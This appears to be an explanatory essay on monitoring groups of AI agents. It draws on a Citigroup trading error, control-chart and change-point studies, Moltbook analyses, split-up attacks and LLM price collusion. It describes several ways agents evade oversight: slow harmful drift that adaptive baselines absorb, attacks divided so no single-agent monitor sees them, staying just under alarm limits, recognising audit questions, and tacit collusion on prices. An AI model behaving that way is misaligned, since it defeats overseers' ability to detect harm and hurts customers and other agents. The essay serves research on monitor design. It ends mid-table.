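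At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window showed the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all at once. A second window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
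| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Stopped by further controls before the sale began | $7 billion |
| Sent to a program for sale over the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically during the sale | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the mistaken orders. The program also limited the damage by splitting the sale into small pieces, which slowed the selling. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The trader cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

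One of the hard blocks stopped any single order above $2 billion, but the London desk had no limit on the total value of a group of orders. Hundreds of orders could each pass the check even though their total was absurdly large. Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on group totals since 2013.

The people responsible for monitoring did not stop any of it. Eight minutes before the mistake, the team that normally monitored such trades had handed over to another desk because of staff leave. That desk did not pass on any of the 284 information alerts or the alerts about suspended orders. While the shares were being sold, Citigroup asked internally and checked news services to find out why prices were falling.

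A separate team watched for signs of a disorderly market, but its system filtered out all but eight of the 284 alerts. Filters like this spare staff from false alarms, but this one hid most of the evidence of a real problem. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later. The FCA fined the firm about £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of British banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

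## How well do outside monitors of AI agents work?

Designers of stock-market surveillance can learn from decades of alerts and court cases. Monitors for groups of AI agents are much newer, and researchers have tested them mostly in small simulations. These tests suggest that a monitor can detect an abrupt change in a group from its agents' answers alone. They also show that it is harder to catch harm that builds up slowly when a monitor tolerates changes that come from learning.

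In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt studied this conflict most directly by adapting the factory control chart to groups of agents.

### From answers to an alarm

A control chart needs a single number to follow, and an agent's behaviour doesn't come as one. The method produces the number in four steps:

1. At regular intervals, the monitor asks every agent the same list of questions.
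2. An embedding model, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, processes the answers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The monitor calculates how far apart any two agents' answers are, and how far each agent's answers have moved over time. It then draws a map in which every agent at every moment is a point, and the distances between points match the calculated ones as closely as possible. The same technique can reconstruct a rough map of a country from a table of distances between its towns.
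4. The points for one moment form a cloud that represents the whole group. The monitor compares each moment's cloud with every other moment's and draws a second map, in which the group at each moment is one point. In order of time, these points form the group's trajectory.

In the tests the second map had only one dimension, so the group's position at any moment was a single number, *φ*. The alarm sounds when

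|*φ* − *μ*| > *kσ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of *φ* over a reference period, and *k* sets the width of the band. Helm and colleagues tried values of 2, 3 and 5 for *k*. With a reference period of 200 steps, their formula for independent, normally distributed data gives a false alarm about once every 21 steps for *k* = 2, once every 320 for *k* = 3, and less than once in 500,000 for *k* = 5. False alarms would be more frequent if each value resembled the one before, as is likely in a group whose members keep learning from each other.

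### Ordinary learning looks like danger

The main simulation had five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and 50 questions. Forty of the questions had permanent answers, and the other ten had answers that changed from time to time, such as the weather or a share price. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers in its memory and had to get the rest from the others, so at every step it asked another randomly chosen agent five questions.

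Agents that kept the first answer they heard soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent information did much better, but their behaviour never settled down, so a useful group in this setting is one that drifts.

Helm and colleagues first calculated the band from steps 100 to 300 and kept it fixed. The group soon drifted out of the band, and the chart raised repeated alarms although nothing was wrong. They then recalculated the band at every step from the previous 200 steps, and this adaptive chart raised few alarms.

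Suppose that learning moves *φ* by the same amount, *c*, at every step. After 200 steps, the average of the previous 200 values is 100.5*c* behind the current value, and their standard deviation is about 58*c*. The current value is then about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, which is inside even the narrowest band. This calculation doesn't depend on why *φ* moves, so the chart can't distinguish steady learning from steady harm.

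To test this, the researchers had one of the five agents turn harmful at step 400. It began to answer some questions with a set phrase instead of the truth, eventually up to 75% of the time. When the change happened within 10 steps, *φ* jumped out of the band and the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the band moved along with *φ* and the chart raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the sudden change, then partly recovered. After the slow change, their accuracy declined gradually and settled lower than it did after the sudden change.

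Helm and colleagues then simulated three groups 100 times each: one with no harmful agent, one with a fairly fast harmful change (100 steps) and one with a slow harmful change (800 steps). To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple rule for looking up stored answers. The fast change produced a clear spike in alarms at every band width. The slow change produced fewer alarms, and with the widest band its alarm rate was almost the same as with no harmful agent. The researchers report how often the alarm sounded at each step, but not the share of harmful changes detected or the average delay.

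### What the theorem proves

Some of this follows mathematically from how the band adapts. After a sudden and lasting change, an adaptive chart is more likely than usual to raise an alarm only while its reference period includes data from before the change. With a 200-step period, the chance of an alarm returns to its usual level after 200 steps, because the new behaviour has become the baseline. A supervisor who dismisses the first alarms, as staff did at OpenAI and Citigroup, may therefore get no reminder.

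The main theorem concerns gradual change. It states that enough harmful agents can shift a group by any amount up to some limit while the chart's alarm rate stays arbitrarily close to its normal false-alarm rate. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- In normal times, the values of *φ* are independent, come from one unchanging distribution and are rarely extreme.
- Harmful answers shift the group roughly in proportion to their number, up to a limit, and the size of the shift is more predictable when there are more harmful agents.
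- When harmful answers are rare, they have little effect on *φ* from one step to the next.

Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is false even in their own simulation, though they expect the result to hold under a weaker version. They did not derive the other assumptions from how agents behave. The theorem therefore identifies a real weakness of adaptive charts, but a supervisor can't use it to estimate how likely a real group is to be harmed in this way.

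A cumulative-sum test would have the same conflict. If its baseline is fixed, changes from ordinary learning add up until they trigger a false alarm, while a moving baseline gradually absorbs the new behaviour as normal. Helm and colleagues suggest running both kinds of monitor together, since one may catch a change that the other misses.

They also conjecture that no monitor can tolerate all legitimate learning and still detect every harmful change, but nobody has proved this. Even if it is true, a supervisor may be able to avoid much of the problem by using outside knowledge. In the simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers, so any movement on those questions after the agents had learned the answers was suspicious. A fixed baseline would suit those 40 questions, and an adaptive one could cover the other ten. This would not catch false answers to the changing questions unless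 the supervisor had another way to check them.

### Groups of up to 100,000 agents

Moltbook and other networks have far more than five agents, so the researchers also simulated groups of 100 to 100,000. These simulations again used the simple rule in place of a language model. The monitor questioned a panel of 100 agents every ten steps, and the panel always included a harmful agent, which a real supervisor could not guarantee.

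With 50 questions in circulation, a single harmful agent got its phrase into every other agent's memory, whatever the group's size. In groups of 1,000 or more, the chart raised 1.4 to 1.8 times as many alarms as in matching groups with no harmful agent. The increase was statistically significant but not very useful. If one group in 100 contains a harmful agent, an alarm that is 1.8 times as likely in such a group raises the estimated probability that the group contains one from 1% to only about 1.8%.

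With 500 questions, false information spread less easily. Ten harmful agents in a group of 100,000 reached only 1% of the others when each agent had about nine contacts, and 11% when every agent could contact every other. A hundred harmful agents, 0.1% of the group, reached 57% when each agent had about a thousand contacts. In that case the chart raised fewer alarms than it did for matching groups without harmful agents, but there were few alarms and the difference is probably due to chance.

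An agent counted as affected if the phrase was in its memory, even if the agent never acted on it. Also, when the phrase came up for the question a simulated agent was answering, the agent passed it on 80% of the time. Agents that check their sources would presumably spread it less.

### Two obstacles to live use

These tests do not yet show that the method can give live warnings. Helm and colleagues drew both maps from the complete record of each simulation, so the group's position at step 400 depends partly on what the agents did hundreds of steps later. The spike in alarms after a sudden change therefore shows that the change was visible in hindsight. A live monitor would have to fix its map using an early reference period and place each new observation on it. Any agent that was already harmful during that period would help define what counts as normal.

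The method also requires the right to question the agents, which few outsiders have. Helm and colleagues warn that a monitor that can only watch the agents may detect much less. An owner could also train an agent to recognise the standard questions and answer them well while behaving differently elsewhere.

Monitors who are allowed to test agents directly may find this just as useful before the agents go into service. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which each agent decided whether to share something based on how many of its contacts had already done so. It reports that measuring this response by querying one agent at a time was enough to predict how a whole network would behave, and that full simulations with language models closely matched the predictions. The predictions worked so well because the agents responded to nothing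 else. Agents with memories or different personalities need more measurements, and the method still has to be tried on real social networks. Auditors can also use it to decide which agents to examine first, usually those with the most contacts.

### Comparing two dates

The control chart developed out of a simpler test that checks only whether agents behave differently on two dates. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2025) tried this test on AI imitations of 99 members of the US Congress. All the imitations ran on the same small language model, and each drew on its politician's tweets up to a given date. Bridgeford and Helm asked them 100 questions about public health, 25 times each, at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. For comparison, they also asked about general politics and about sweets and chocolate.

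The test measures how far an agent has moved on the map between the two dates. It then randomly shuffles the agent's answers between the dates many times, measuring the distance after each shuffle. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the test flags a change. A second version does the same for a whole group by randomly swapping each agent's two dates.

The four largest shifts in the answers on public health all fell in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pattern was weaker for politics and absent for sweets. This is good evidence that a monitor can detect the effect of a real outside event from answers alone. But the agents' answers changed to some extent on every topic, so a supervisor who treated every detected change as dangerous would have raised alarms about sweets too.

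Bridgeford and Helm measured error rates on simulated data. The test for single agents was meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents but flagged between 5% and 10%. With 99 agents, that means roughly five to ten false alarms per comparison. The group version had a false alarm rate of about 5%. For a fairly small change, the single-agent test's detection rate rose from 55% to 90% as the number of agents rose from 2 to 100, because a larger group gives the map more points of reference. The group version detected nearly every change once the agents answered 16 to 32 different questions.

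The study involved no harmful event to warn of, so this test has no measured lead time. The dates were also about six months apart, which is far too long for most dangers. More frequent checks would take a lot of computing time, since collecting the answers for one topic and one date took about three hours on a high-end AI chip. The agents imitating politicians also never talked to each other, so any interaction was among the real politicians, whose tweets the agents then used.

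Bridgeford and Helm note that the test can't separate normal drift from abnormal change, and suggest first measuring how fast a healthy group drifts. The adaptive control chart is one way to do that.

### How fast, and at what cost in false alarms?

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured delay and false alarms in a live setting, but for a much simpler group, two small neural networks that learned by trial and error. One received the target's colour and had to signal it to the other, which then moved towards the target. Halfway through 40,000 rounds, the researchers changed which target earned the reward. The monitor had access only to the pair's score in each round.

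They compared three versions of the monitor. The table gives averages over three runs.

| What the monitor tested | Delay in rounds | Alarms before the change | Repeat alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed scores | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Sudden movements in the smoothed scores | 251 | 11 | 11 |

The fastest version raised 298 false alarms in 20,000 rounds, or about one every 67 rounds, so an alarm within 104 rounds of the change could easily have been a coincidence. The third version raised a false alarm only about once every 1,900 rounds, which makes its 251-round delay much more convincing. The monitor that tested raw scores raised no false alarms but was almost useless.

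Studies of single AI systems have found similar problems. According to *Who Drifted* (2026), a common method that compares recent results with a baseline after every observation raised false alarms in 67% to 75% of cases where nothing had changed. A 5% risk of error at each check adds up over many checks. A test designed for repeated checking had a false-alarm rate of 3% and still detected 83% to 100% of real changes.

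*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a clearer failure. Monitors of long conversations with language models detected at most 7% of changes in one experiment. In another, most versions of the main monitor could not keep false alarms down to 5% at any threshold, and monitors using other measures caught at most 11% of changes. The models' answers got worse from the first turn, even in conversations meant to represent normal behaviour, so there was no healthy period from which to calculate a baseline.

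Lead time, the interval between an alarm and the harm it warns of, is harder to find in the literature. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, measured it in a simulation. A population of agents made 400 decisions per step, each of one of eight types, and one type was forbidden. The monitor compared the observed mix of decisions with the expected mix by calculating

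*M* = 1 − *D*/ln 2,

where *D* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. *M* is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

This monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before forbidden decisions became common enough to count as a violation. A monitor that only counted forbidden decisions gave 12 steps. Both had a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and eventually detected every case.

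The extra warning came from the design of the simulation. In every dangerous case, De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues made the mix of permitted decisions change for 70 steps before forbidden decisions began to increase. They don't claim that real agents would show this early sign, and without it most of the advantage would probably disappear. The simulation generated decisions at random from set probabilities, so it involved no language models or interactions between agents.

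### Watching Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, lets researchers try view-only monitoring on a real population. It opened on 28 January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments and votes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only about 185,000 active ones, which had written more than 4 million posts.

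Within days of Moltbook's opening, agents there appeared to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and publishing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of this activity, which news reports around the world presented as a sign that machines were developing a society of their own.

Li's method uses only post times. Most Moltbook agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li attributed to human influence. None of the six famous stories began with a clearly autonomous agent.

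The classification is rather shaky. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, would have a ratio of about 0.7, so Li's method would not class it as autonomous even if no person intervened. Posts that a person schedules at regular intervals could also look autonomous. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to log their agents in again. But Li writes in one place that human-influenced agents came back first, and in another that autonomous agents resumed posting before their owners returned.

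Still, other evidence suggests that the public alarm was at least partly false. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw had allowed people to post as any agent. Outside observers could not tell these posts from the agents' own.

Li's evidence of organised spam is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Counting comments per account could have flagged them within hours. Checking for repetitive wording would not have, because their wording was more varied than the average account's.

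Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, searched for coordination more systematically. They looked for bursts of activity in which at least five agents commented or voted on the same post within ten minutes, and found 5,479 in 30 days. The average burst lasted about four minutes. Their program saved a copy of the site's main pages only every 10.5 hours on average, so a burst of that length had less than a 1% chance of being under way when a copy was made. They found the bursts afterwards from the time stamps on individual comments and votes. To intervene during a burst, a supervisor would need those time stamps live and an automatic response.

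Many of the bursts were also harmless. When the researchers excluded known platform maintenance accounts, the number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, so a supervisor who treated every burst as an attack would have been wrong more than half the time because of maintenance alone. The true share of false alarms is unknown because the researchers could identify malicious activity only from the platform's spam labels, which nobody had checked by hand. Posts with bursts received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts, but that figure includes the comments and votes in the bursts themselves.

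Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, tracked what the agents wrote about. About every six hours, starting in April, a program collected up to 750 recent posts and used an embedding model to measure how similar they were to each other and to the previous sample. Kopteva fixed the schedule and measurements in advance, which reduces the risk of finding a pattern only because many methods were tried.

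After Kopteva removed what all the samples had in common, most of the similarity between successive samples faded within about four to six hours. This is roughly the interval between samples, so the program can't follow faster changes. Some apparent patterns also depended on the method. In April and May, the similarity of posts within each sample seemed to rise and fall in a cycle, but the cycle vanished when Kopteva removed the long-term trend a different way.

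Even a real change is hard to interpret from outside. If many agents start to write about the same thing, they may be influencing each other or reacting separately to the same news, and Kopteva's measurements can't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to a supervisor because blocking messages between agents could halt the spread of a false belief but wouldn't stop a shared reaction to news.

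The baseline is a problem here too, because agents' behaviour changes in the ordinary course of events. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of the communities they posted in. In Kopteva's data, the average similarity of posts within a sample fell from 0.111 in April to 0.095 in June, then rose to 0.123 in early August. A supervisor who had set a narrow fixed band in April would probably have had alarms for both the fall and the rise, with no evidence that either was harmful.

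## What can AI agents do together that looks normal from outside?

The monitors described so far raise an alarm when behaviour changes or stands out, so they miss harmful group behaviour that does neither. A group can break a rule while each of its agents behaves as usual. Sellers' agents can keep prices too high from the start, which makes the harm part of the baseline. Agents can also learn an alarm's threshold and stay just below it.

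### Two kilns on one circuit

Suppose a pottery studio has two electric kilns, each run by a different owner's AI agent. Each kiln draws 6 kilowatts when on, and the studio's wiring can safely carry 10. Normally, a coin toss each evening decides which kiln runs that night. Then the arrangement goes wrong, and the coin toss instead decides whether both kilns run or neither does.

| | Kiln A | Kiln B | Total load |
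|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | On half the nights, at random | On half the nights, at random | Always 6 kW |
| After the change | On half the nights, at random | On half the nights, at random | 0 or 12 kW |

Neither kiln's own record changes, so someone who watches only one kiln can't detect the problem, however good their monitor is. Someone who adds the two loads sees it on the first night that both kilns run. A monitor that tracked only the whole studio's monthly average would still miss the overload, because that average stays at about 6 kilowatts.

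The high-frequency traders of 2010 were a looser example, since their selling was normal for them and did damage only after other buyers had left.

### A limit on watching agents singly

Hu and Wang (2026) proved a general version of this result in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*. They consider an attack split among several agents so that each part looks harmless and the harm appears only when the parts are combined.

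The theorem compares what a monitor sees of one part during an attack with what it sees in harmless traffic. Let *ε* be the largest difference between the two in the probability of anything the monitor could observe. Then for any monitor that looks at one part at a time,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *ε*.

The proof is that an alarm depends only on what the monitor observes, so its probability can't differ between the two cases by more than *ε*. For the kilns, *ε* is zero, so a monitor of one kiln is no better than a random alarm. If *ε* is 0.02 and the monitor gives false alarms on 5% of harmless parts, it can flag at most 7% of harmful ones.

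The theorem assumes that the parts of an attack look like normal traffic. If they do, a better monitor of single agents won't help. The theorem doesn't show that real attacks meet this assumption.

It is not much better to check every part and raise the alarm if any of them looks suspicious. With three parts and the same figures, this rule detects at most 21% of attacks, and its false-alarm rate rises to about 14% if the false alarms are independent. Most of the extra detection comes from raising the alarm more often, whether or not there is an attack. With dozens of parts the limit is much weaker, because faint differences can add up, as in a cumulative-sum test. If *ε* is exactly zero, the individual parts contain no evidence to add up.

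### What a view of the whole group recovers

Hu and Wang also tested monitors on attacks in which three agents each contributed part of a harmful program. The agents ran on small, fairly old models. When no monitor intervened, the attacks succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

Each monitor's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An existing detector that checked one step at a time scored 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that were only split up, but about 0.5 when each part looked harmless. Splitting an attack therefore doesn't hide it if the parts still contain clues.

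A monitor that examined the combined output, and was trained only on harmless examples, scored 0.874, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% it caught only 25% of the attacks, and at 1% it caught 6%. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, about one in 200 alarms at the 5% setting would be correct.

The monitor's performance also depended heavily on the harmless traffic. It searched for traces of program code, so it usually ranked harmless programming jobs as more suspicious than the attacks. A stricter version scored 0.406, worse than chance, when the harm was an instruction in ordinary language.

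Access to all the data was not enough either, because a supervisor can still calculate the wrong thing from it, as in the monthly-average problem. One monitor had all the parts but no information about how the attackers had disguised them, and it blocked none of 50 attacks. A language model that tried to reconstruct the hidden whole led to only 6 blocks in 50. It flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless cases. Only a monitor that was given the type of disguise in advance blocked all 50, and Hu and Wang treat it as an upper limit on what is possible, not as a usable defence.

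Good results on a standard test may also mean little. On one public benchmark for agent safety, a program that used only the length of each record scored 0.94. Its score fell to chance when the harmful and harmless records had matching lengths.

### How prices rise without a message

Pricing programs can arrive at high prices without exchanging messages or being told to charge them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the classic demonstration, using an older kind of program that learns by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given what both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and it updates the table after each result.

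When two of these programs competed, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing sellers. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

The simulated market shows why the threat of such a response is enough. Each unit costs $1 to supply, if the units are dollars. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, who reused this market for language models, put the competitive price at about $1.47 and the monopoly price at about $1.92. The demand formula then gives these profits for seller A:

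| Prices | A's profit per 100 potential customers |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.70 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41.20 |
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.30 |

A gains about $7.50 once by undercutting B. If B responds with competitive prices for even one period, A then loses about $11.40 compared with leaving its price alone. A program that has learned to expect this response will keep its price high, and so will its rival.

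Two checks support this explanation. Programs that couldn't remember earlier prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, set prices close to the competitive level. So did programs that put little weight on future profits.

The programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle in a typical setting, which made it doubtful that real firms would use them. Language models are fast enough to remove that objection. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told agents in plain language to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they cooperate or avoid price wars. The agents saw each other's prices but could not communicate, and they reached high prices within 300 periods. Later tests with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

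Small differences in the instructions affected prices. When the instructions mentioned selling more by lowering the price, agents charged less, though still more than the competitive level. Fish and colleagues then replaced an agent's written reasoning at one point in a run with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent charged substantially more afterward, so this kind of reasoning seems to be part of the cause of the high prices.

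### How robust is the effect?

Most of these experiments paired identical agents, which makes coordination easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar, patient agents | 22% |
| Three similar, patient agents | 36% |
| Four similar, patient agents | 11% |
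| Five similar, patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Collusion among five different sellers therefore looks much less likely than the early experiments suggested. But a difference in ability didn't make collusion less likely, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Many real markets also have only two or three sellers.

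How a firm sets up its agent may affect prices as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every period. Prices moved close to the competitive level when agents instead received summaries of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods.

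In a related market, Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. They ran each variation only five times and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a regulator who knew the model and the instructions but not the data the agent received could easily misjudge the risk.

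### When the baseline is the harm

In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, 64% of runs ended with both programs charging constant prices. A control chart with a baseline from such a period would treat $1.92 as normal, so it would raise no alarm while customers overpaid but would raise one if competition broke out. A steady price is also not a reliable sign of collusion. When Bichler and colleagues paired differently configured agents, one sometimes held a high price and occasionally dropped it to win customers, so prices were high but fluctuated.

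The supervisor therefore has to judge whether the price level itself is too high, which requires knowing what the price would be under competition. By the same demand formula, $1.92 would be the competitive price if each unit cost about $1.53 instead of $1, so an outsider who sees only prices can't tell high costs from collusion.

One approach is to audit a seller for regret, the extra profit it could have made by charging different prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) improves a test of this kind so that fewer competitive programs fail it. But the audit relies on a cost inferred from the data, so some programs that keep prices high can pass because their behaviour is consistent with a high cost.

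### How well do cartel screens work?

Competition authorities and researchers have long used statistical screens to decide which markets or contracts are worth investigating. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway contracts, distinguishes structural screens, which pick out markets where a cartel would be easy to run, from methods that look for suspicious bids. Bids in a rigged tender often have a lopsided distribution. For example, a cartel's chosen winner might bid 100 while the others bid 108, 109 and 110 in order to lose.

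An honest outsider who bids 103 would blur this pattern. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) found that screens based on all the bids in a tender work less well when some bidders are not in the cartel. It presents a method that classifies correctly about as often as earlier screens, even with outsiders present. Researchers have trained such methods on data from several countries, including Switzerland and Brazil.

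The share of tenders classified correctly is a poor guide to how well a screen would work for an authority, because it combines false alarms with missed cartels and depends on how many tenders in the test were rigged. If one tender in 20 is rigged, and a screen correctly classifies 90% of rigged tenders and 90% of honest ones, about two thirds of its alarms are false. That may be acceptable when an alarm leads only to a closer look, but not when it is treated as proof of guilt.

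A screen is also trained on cartels that investigators have exposed. Human cartels that stayed hidden may have bid differently, and AI agents that never agreed on anything may also bid differently. An authority would need results from markets run by such agents before it could trust the screen's error rates.

Tests of price levels can't distinguish some collusion from honest pricing. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs profitable collusion that leaves each seller's usual range of prices unchanged and coordinates only how the sellers' prices combine, much as the two kilns each kept their usual pattern. A test of price levels that wrongly flags 5% of honest markets therefore flags exactly 5% of these collusive ones. Audits based on regret didn't distinguish collusive markets from honest ones either, and the paper reproduced the mechanism with language-model agents.

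A monitor that compared sellers could see that their prices were linked, but sellers who lawfully use the same software or data can produce the same link. The paper therefore recommends asking instead how many independent decision-makers the market has, which can be determined from public data. If ten sellers rely on two pricing systems, the market may be less competitive than it looks, whether or not anyone has colluded.

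Agents may also communicate in ways that look like ordinary activity, so a lack of suspicious messages doesn't prove that they are acting independently.

### Should alarms be secret?

An agent can learn to avoid an alarm without intending to deceive. If it loses money whenever a monitor stops it, its training or experience will favour staying within the monitor's limit. For example, if a marketplace stops any seller who raises a price by more than 5% in a week, an agent that settles on 4.9% a week never triggers the alarm, but its price rises by 61% in ten weeks. This resembles the slow drift that adaptive baselines absorb, except that the rule encourages it. It is also the opposite of the magnet effect, because the agent stops short of the limit.

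In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect advanced agents to behave this way. They propose keeping the triggers hidden and changing them continually, which they compare to a financial audit. They would also withhold the details of the monitoring system from the agents.

Suppose the marketplace secretly draws a new limit between 3% and 7% each week. An agent that raises its price by 4.9% each week has a 47.5% chance of being stopped each time, and about an 8% chance of doing this four weeks in a row without being stopped. To be sure of avoiding the limit, it has to keep its increases below 3%. But an honest seller whose costs have just risen may need to raise its price by 4.5%. The secret limit would stop this seller 37.5% of the time, although the fixed limit never would have.

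Secret triggers would therefore make it harder for honest owners to plan. Someone whose agent was stopped could not check whether the supervisor had applied the rule correctly, and the supervisor could adjust a limit afterwards to hide a mistake or favour a friend. Outside researchers would also struggle to work out the false-alarm rate. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests, or the agents, could capture the body that runs the safeguards, so they want overseers to remain accountable, which is harder when the triggers are secret.

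A reasonable compromise is to decide how secret a trigger should be by what happens when it is reached. If an alarm only prompts a second look, an honest agent loses little by not knowing the exact trigger. A halt that stops everyone's business needs a published limit, because surprise halts are costly and owners have to prepare for them. A supervisor that uses secret triggers could publish what it measures and the range of possible limits, and give an independent reviewer a sealed record of the exact settings in advance. Secrecy doesn't help in cases like the kilns, because no limit on a single agent would separate normal from harmful behaviour.

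### What would access to the inside add?

Inside access would help most with explaining why a price is high. An investigator who could rerun an agent could show it a price cut by a rival and see whether it retaliated, instead of waiting for a real one. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines whether such responses can reveal collusion even when the auditor knows nothing about demand or how the programs were trained. Lee and Park point out that tests with hypothetical price cuts take a lot of computing and that an agent might recognise the test and adapt. An investigator with access to the set-up could also check what market data the agent receives, which work by Bichler and colleagues suggests is important.

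Reading the agents' reasoning is less dependable. Lee and Park compared what nine models wrote about their pricing with what the models did. On the paper's collusion score, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three sellers, they scored 0.36 and 0.27 respectively.

Sonnet 4.5 openly described cooperative intentions, and its prices matched them, but it was below average at identifying which factors drove its prices. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of those factors, but it also kept prices above the competitive level. An accurate explanation therefore doesn't show that an agent is pricing competitively, and an auditor who investigated only agents with misleading explanations could overlook GPT-5.

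Lee and Park conclude that reading the models' reasoning can't be the only safeguard. Their results support this, but they don't show that reading it is useless. Lee and Park did not build a monitor that searches for cooperative plans and measure its detection and false-alarm rates, and they say a regulator could have recognised the coordination in the Claude models' reasoning. The three-seller results also come from only six runs per model and vary a lot.

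An agent's reasoning might similarly reveal that it was trying to stay just below an alarm limit. The reasoning would be less likely to reveal this if the agent had only learned a habit that happened to avoid the alarm. Tomašev and colleagues think that methods for examining a model's internal workings can't yet replace tests of its behaviour.

When harm is divided among agents, seeing inside one of them may add nothing. Hu and Wang's theorem applies to any view of a single part, even one that includes the agent's reasoning, as long as that reasoning also looks normal. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, an agent that didn't know the purpose of its small job could hardly have revealed it. To find the pattern, an investigator needs records from the whole group, and there may be no single owner who has them all.

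A regulator with full access to every pricing agent would still need data on costs and demand across the market to work out the competitive price and decide whether customers were paying too much. Keppo and colleagues argue that measuring prices is currently the only practical way to diagnose collusion, and that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them.

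## Which market safeguards would work for AI agents?

Audit trails and automatic pauses could work for AI agents where one operator controls who takes part, as in a marketplace or a company's own systems. On the open internet they would mostly fail, because nobody can make every agent identify itself or order all of them to stop. Even for an operator with full control, stopping an agent would be harder than halting trading in a share, because the agent may be halfway through a task.

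### What markets have that agents often lack

A market price sums up in a single number what thousands of traders are doing. Agents that write code, answer customers and book flights produce no such number, so a supervisor has to construct a measure. Shares also trade on a limited number of known venues, and regulators have the legal power to demand records and stop trading. Exchanges can cancel some trades at obviously wrong prices, but nobody can take back a confidential file once an agent has sent it to another company.

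Some settings resemble a market more than others. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no common authority.

| Setting | One number for the whole group | Closed venue | Who can halt it | Can anyone undo actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
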